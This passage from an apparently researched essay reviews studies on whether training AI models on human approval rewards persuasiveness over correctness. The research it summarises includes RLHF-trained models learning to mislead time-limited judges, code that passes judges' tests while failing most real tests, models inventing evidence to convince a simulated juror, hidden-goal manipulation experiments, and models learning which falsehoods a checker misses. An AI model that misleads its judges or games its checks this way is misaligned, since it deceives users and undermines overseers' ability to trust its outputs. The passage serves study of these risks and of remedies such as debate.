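In the conversations Jones and colleagues pooled, where the adviser's record couldn't affect the answer, people sided with a model arguing for the correct answer 81% of the time and with one arguing for the wrong answer 71% of the time. Nearly all of the difference came from people who were already confident. Arguing for the correct answer gave the model an advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% confident and about 17 points with people who were 90% confident, because greater confidence made people much harder to persuade when they were right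 but not when they were wrong. When the adviser gave only an answer with no explanation, even confident people did no better at rejecting wrong answers, so they seem to need an argument they can find flaws in.

This advantage is fragile. In 12 of the 677 conversations, the model conceded that the participant was right, nearly always when it was defending a false answer. Without those conversations, the overall advantage falls just short of statistical significance, although its link with confidence remains. The analysis was exploratory, and participants were not paid extra for correct answers.

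The link with confidence may explain why Costello and colleagues found no average advantage for truth. They chose people who were unsure about their conspiracy theory, the group for whom truth helped least in the adviser experiments. A model might have much more trouble convincing someone who firmly rejects a conspiracy theory, but neither study tested that. Confidence is also not a reliable defence in itself. Jones and colleagues picked questions that people often get wrong, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

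## The cost of being convincing compared with the cost of being correct

Listeners who can't tell a model's false claims from its true ones will reward both alike. If a developer trains the model on such listeners' reactions, it may become much more convincing and no more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Written out as an argument, the worry has three steps:

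1. Training rewards approval, and people approve of what convinces them.
2. Beyond some level of capability, it costs less to make a model's output more convincing than to make it more correct.
3. Training beyond that level therefore improves the model's ability to convince more than its correctness.

Cost here means compute, training data and the work of checking answers. The argument doesn't assume that anyone wants a deceptive model.

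### What approval pays for

It is true almost by definition that approval rewards convincing output. How strongly approval also rewards correctness is less obvious. Suppose a model answers a share *c* of questions correctly, and its judges approve a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *w* of the wrong ones. Then:

approval = a × c + w × (1 − c)

Training can raise approval by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more convincing. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, and let a and w be the shares of correct and wrong answers that judges approve. Raising c by one percentage point adds (a − w) points of approval, and raising w by one point adds (1 − c). If judges approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and half the answers are correct, overall approval is 65%, and raising either c or w by one point adds half a point. Training will then favour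 whichever is easier to raise.

Progress on either correctness or convincingness makes the other less valuable. If wrong answers are convincing enough that judges approve 65% of them, a one-point gain in accuracy raises approval by only a quarter of a point. If the model gets 90% of answers right, making the wrong ones more convincing hardly raises approval. An early lead for either therefore tends to grow, and the same reward could produce a mostly correct model or a mostly misleading one.

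How hard it is to convince people depends mainly on the judges, while how hard it is to be correct depends mainly on the task. Judges who can check an arithmetic answer in seconds approve almost no wrong ones, however well the model writes, but judges who have three minutes to assess a claim about a long document will approve many false ones. So there is probably no single level of capability at which being convincing becomes easier than being correct. The risk of convincing but wrong answers is greatest on tasks that are hard for the model and even harder for the judge to check, and people give more of these tasks to more capable models.

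### A limited stock of facts

In political conversations, one possible difficulty in staying correct is that AI models run out of reliable facts. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how large this effect might be.

Suppose a language model has *s* reliable facts on an issue, all true, and uses them first. Each further claim is true with probability *q*. If it makes *n* claims in a conversation, with *n* at least as large as *s*, the accuracy share is:

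(s + q(n − s)) / n

A developer who wants an accuracy share of at least *A* can rearrange this to find the largest number of claims the model may make:

n = s(1 − q) / (A − q)

If a model has 8 reliable facts and its further claims are true half the time, an accuracy floor of 90% allows it 10 claims, of which 9 are true. A floor of 70% allows 20 claims, of which 14 are true. If each claim adds 0.30 pp of persuasion, as the comparison of prompts suggested, the lower floor adds 3 pp. Gaining 3 pp with a larger model would take 44 to 77 times the compute, depending on which of the two slopes reported by Hackenburg and colleagues applies. Lowering the floor takes no extra compute, so a developer who cares only about persuasion would do that first.

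The formula sets no limit on *n* if further claims are true at least as often as the floor requires. If they were true only 83% of the time, a model with the same 8 facts could still make 20 claims and meet the 90% floor.

The commercial models in the third *Science* experiment allow a rough comparison. Each model has an average number of claims and a share of accurate claims for the information prompt, and the same two figures for the other seven prompts together, which is enough to solve for *s* and *q*.

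| Model | Reliable facts (s) | Accuracy of further claims (q) | Claims allowed by a 90% floor | Claims allowed by a 70% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1 | 83% | 3 | no limit |
| GPT-4.5 | 4 | 66% | 5 | 36 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 5 | 54% | 6 | 14 |
| Grok-3 | 8 | 28% | 9 | 14 |

A formula with two unknowns can always fit two points, so the table doesn't test the formula. Some of the estimates are also odd. The older GPT-4o can surely state more than one reliable fact per issue. Its estimate is so low because its accuracy hardly fell as it made more claims, which leaves no sharp boundary between facts and guesses. The two GPT-4o releases also get very different values, so the estimated stock of knowledge must depend partly on post-training.

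With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o makes 28 claims per conversation. A 70% accuracy floor would halve that number, reducing its persuasive effect by about 4 pp at 0.30 pp per claim, or by about 2.5 pp if claims have diminishing returns. The older GPT-4o already exceeds the floor, so it would lose no persuasiveness.

The weakest part of the illustration is the figure of 0.30 pp per claim, which is only a correlation. The formula also assumes that a floor works only by limiting the number of claims. In the conspiracy experiments, the truth constraint hardly changed that number but weakened the case for the theories far more than the case against them. How much persuasion a floor removes depends on which side the evidence favours, so a single value of *s* for an issue is too simple.

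### What size buys

In the illustration, a larger model may have more reliable facts, and the claims it makes beyond them may be true more often. If both improve faster with size than the model's writing does, the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy should become milder as models grow.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of how factual recall varies with model size. The researchers asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics without looking anything up. Software then searched for each reference in catalogues such as OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and compared its title, authors, year, journal and identifier with the real record. The researchers combined this comparison with a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic to produce a quality score from 0 to 1.

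For the main analysis they used 16 models whose sizes are public, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Average quality rose in a straight line against the logarithm of size (R² = 0.79). They also fitted a formula to each combination of model and topic:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters, which must be in billions for the formula to give sensible values; S is the number of scholarly works on the topic; and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers couldn't observe how often a topic appears in training data, so they used the number of works as a proxy. The formula explains about 60% of the variation. The table gives its predictions for the best-covered and worst-covered topics in the study.

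| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 40 billion | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 400 billion | 0.81 | 0.34 |

Making a model ten times larger helps as much as a roughly 1,600-fold increase in the amount written about a topic. But for the largest models, most of the remaining gains are in obscure subjects, where improvement requires much larger models. Smith and colleagues estimate that a quality of 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times their largest model. The coefficients they print give about 33 trillion, still some 20 times larger. A model could therefore draw on many reliable facts when arguing about a well-known issue, but not when arguing about a local planning dispute.

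The researchers tested only scholarly references in English, and references may be overrepresented in training data. Their results are also correlational, since larger models often have better training data. The lead researcher co-founded the company that makes the checking software. Other members of the team compared the software with human ratings that excluded his and found 94.4% agreement.

Persuasiveness seems to grow more slowly with model size than the share of verified references does, though the two scales aren't comparable. Among Meta's Llama models, the share of references that the software fully verified more than doubled, from 30% at 8 billion parameters to 72% at 405 billion. In the *Science* study, the persuasive effect of models with generic training rose by 29% over the same range, from 5.93 to 7.64 pp.

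Much smaller models show a similar pattern. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) tested 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. It measured linguistic competence with tests of grammar, word meaning and whether one sentence follows from another, and factual knowledge with trivia questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. Factual scores rose about twice as fast as linguistic scores with the logarithm of model size, with slopes of 0.059 and 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. Size explained 81% of the variation in factual knowledge and about half of the variation in linguistic competence.

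Part of this difference may come from the tests. Many of the language tasks have only two or three possible answers, so guessing earns a fairly high score and leaves less room to improve. None of them measures persuasion, and a model can choose the right sentence from a pair without being able to persuade anyone. Still, the results don't support the idea that larger models improve mainly in fluency.

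Collado-Montañez and colleagues also measured how well models used facts in a passage they had just read. Size mattered much less among the top models on this measure. A model with 9 billion parameters scored highest, ahead of both models with 32 billion. Developers may therefore get correct claims more cheaply by supplying reliable text than by training a larger model.

### Cheap training can go either way

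These results count against the second step of the worry where model size is concerned. As models grow, they become more knowledgeable at least as fast as they become more articulate, and the chat-tuned models in the *Science* study became both more accurate and more persuasive with size. Post-training is different because it can change how a model uses its knowledge without adding to it.

The reward model in the *Science* study is the clearest case. It made the two Llama models more persuasive and slightly less accurate without adding to their knowledge.

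The training data was also fairly cheap. The team used 56,283 conversations, and conversations in the study lasted about nine minutes. At £12 an hour, the rate paid in the study of expert persuaders, the participants' time would cost about £100,000. This is only a rough estimate, because the *Science* team paid a fixed fee instead, and it excludes computing. Participants rated the issue before and after each conversation, and these ratings provided the labels.

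Accuracy labels require an extra step because a listener's rating doesn't show whether a claim was true. But the *Science* team automated that step for more than 400,000 claims, so it could have used the same conversations to train a reward model on accuracy, or on a mixture of accuracy and persuasion. Fine-tuning did make the Llama models more accurate, so cheap training can improve accuracy as well. However, developers get persuasion labels as a by-product of conversations with people, while they have to decide to collect accuracy labels.

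### Training on approval when there is an answer key

Wen and colleagues used two tasks where every answer is right or wrong, which makes them a better test of the argument than political claims, whose conclusions nobody can score. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for one of two answers to a question about it. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem, and the benchmark's tests, 34 per problem on average, determined whether the program worked.

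The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict what people approve of and the language model learns to score well on that model's predictions. They tried two rewards for the reading task. One imitated human judgements of arguments about reading questions, and the other came from a public website where users compare chatbots' answers. Too few human judgements existed for programming, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which is close to how they saw people check programs by hand.

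Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers that judges approved, before → after | Judges' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
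| Reading, judgements of such arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The share of approved wrong answers covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares the two versions on the same questions. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but they still made more mistakes. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judges wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

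In the approval formula, training raised *w* and barely changed *c*. Nobody had told the models to mislead. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models were correct more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

This experiment became a standard example of the problem, but when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found serious faults. In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded right. The language model received a passage cut down to a few hundred tokens. Using GPT-4o, the researchers estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

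Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, but gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When they kept the newer model but again cut the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

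According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. This is partly fair, since people often judge answers without reading everything relevant. But the team's article didn't mention the cuts, and a model that can't find the right answer can only learn to sound right. The reading experiment therefore shows what training on approval does when the model can't find the correct answer. In the rerun the model could find it, and the same kind of training made its answers more accurate.

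The re-analysis is also limited, because it covers one of the three settings and includes no new human judges. It makes a milder criticism of the programming task, that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and nobody has rerun that task with the fault corrected. Chandna and colleagues question how often ordinary training leads models to mislead, but they don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to do so. In the Old Bailey experiments of 2026, models invented evidence to convince a simulated juror. These experiments give cleaner evidence of the incentive, but they rewarded models directly for the juror's belief and no people took part.

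### Adding an opponent

Another remedy, based on the approval formula, is to make wrong answers harder to approve, for example by having a second model argue the other side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using the same collection of reading questions and judges who couldn't see the story.

In a debate, two copies of a model each argued for one of two answers over three rounds. In what the researchers call consultancy, a single model argued for an answer that was correct in half the cases, and the judge could ask it questions. Both formats had a 900-word transcript limit, so neither had an advantage in length. The models could quote the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine.

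| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the arguing models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using another model to choose the one most likely to convince, much as the *Science* team did with its reward model. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this made verdicts less accurate when there was a single adviser, because choosing the most convincing version helped advisers with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right only half the time. In debates, greater persuasiveness made verdicts more accurate. The models argued better for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for better models.

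Optimising for persuasion therefore led towards the truth or away from it, depending on whether an opponent could reply. Nearly all the political experiments resemble the single adviser, since one model argues one side to a listener with no opponent. The corrective conversations after the conspiracy experiments worked a little like a delayed reply from an opponent.

Debate may be less useful for political questions than for reading questions. Each reading question had one right answer that careful readers agreed on, and the debaters could prove a point by quoting the story. A text rarely settles an argument about housing policy. The models are also two years old, and it is unclear whether arguing for the correct answer would still be an advantage when the debaters know far more than the judge about everything, including which quotations are misleading.

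In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

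The explanations made no detectable difference to how often people were right. They did make people follow the model more, most clearly when the explanation was neutral. In an unplanned analysis by Marusich and colleagues, people's reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. The predictions were almost the same in every condition, so the explanations increased agreement without making the model more accurate. A developer who rewarded a model for being followed would be rewarding it for the explanation. The extremely persuasive style did no better than the neutral one, though, so adding rhetoric isn't a reliable way to win agreement.

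### Opinions have no answer key

One objection to this argument is that political questions don't always have right answers. Whether Britain should nationalise its railways depends partly on values, so a model that persuades people to support nationalisation hasn't necessarily misled them, and only the claims it makes to persuade them can be true or false.

The political experiments therefore support only the narrower conclusion that training and prompting for persuasion can make a model's claims less accurate. They don't show that these methods lead people to worse opinions. The reading and programming tasks fill that gap only partly, because their judges worked under tight time limits on questions with a single right answer, and the best-known result has the faults just described. The argument about trading correctness for persuasiveness would apply most directly to medical or legal questions,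 where correct answers exist but non-experts can't check them. The evidence here is thinnest on those questions.

### The models were told to persuade

Every persuading model in the *Science* study had instructions to change people's minds, whereas a chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday has none. If the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy appears only under such instructions, it would matter for propagandists but much less for everyday use.

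Both GPT-4o releases received the same prompts, so the instructions can't explain the gap between them. But the gap has been observed only when the models were told to persuade, and nobody has measured whether it also appears in other conversations, such as those about holidays.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, varied the instructions given to Gemini 3 Pro. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative techniques. In another, it had the hidden goal but was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

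In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. This gives some reason to doubt that manipulation is the easiest way to influence people. In the political experiments, fabrication also added little once the number of claims was fixed. But the model in Akbulut and colleagues' study had a hidden goal in both conditions, so the results can't show what an assistant does when its only aim is to please the user. The worry is mostly about that case, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues is still the closest attempt to study it in people.

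### Accurate claims can support a wrong conclusion

A minimum standard of accuracy also doesn't stop a model from misleading people by selecting which true claims to present. In the reading experiment, the trained model sometimes supported a wrong answer with real passages from the text, which could fool even judges who looked them up.

The floor could make this worse, because if training punishes false claims and still rewards belief change, choosing among true facts becomes the easiest way left to persuade. The illustrative model can't represent this because it counts how many claims are true and ignores the overall impression they give. To discourage selective use of facts, a reward would have to compare the listener's final belief with what all the evidence supports. That is feasible for a reading question, but for a policy dispute, somebody would first have to decide what the evidence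 supports, which is often what people disagree about. An opponent in a debate removes part of this difficulty by supplying the facts that the first model left out.

### Checking is getting cheaper too

Better models make claims easier to check, as well as making people easier to persuade. In the *Science* study, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated claims about as well as a professional fact-checker. The software that checked scholarly references in 2026 never accepted an invented one in 301 comparisons with human ratings, and its 17 mistakes were all real references that it failed to confirm. If checking a claim becomes almost free, developers can reward accuracy as easily as approval, and it matters much less that being convincing is easier than being correct.

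A checker that is good enough to measure accuracy may still be too unreliable to use in training. Suppose it wrongly passes one false claim in ten. That has little effect on an average over thousands of claims. But if a model generates twelve different false claims and the developer's system keeps any that pass, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets through. Lowering the checker's error rate to one in a hundred cuts that chance to 11%. Reinforcement learning also favors claims that pass, but over many more attempts, and the model can learn which kinds of falsehood the checker misses.

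The kind of error a checker makes therefore matters as much as the number of errors. A checker that rejects some true claims but almost never accepts a false one would teach a model to keep to claims that are easy to confirm, which would leave the model fewer facts to use and might make it slightly less persuasive. Training against a checker that accepts anything plausible would again make wrong answers more convincing, because that checker would have the same weakness as a hurried human judge.
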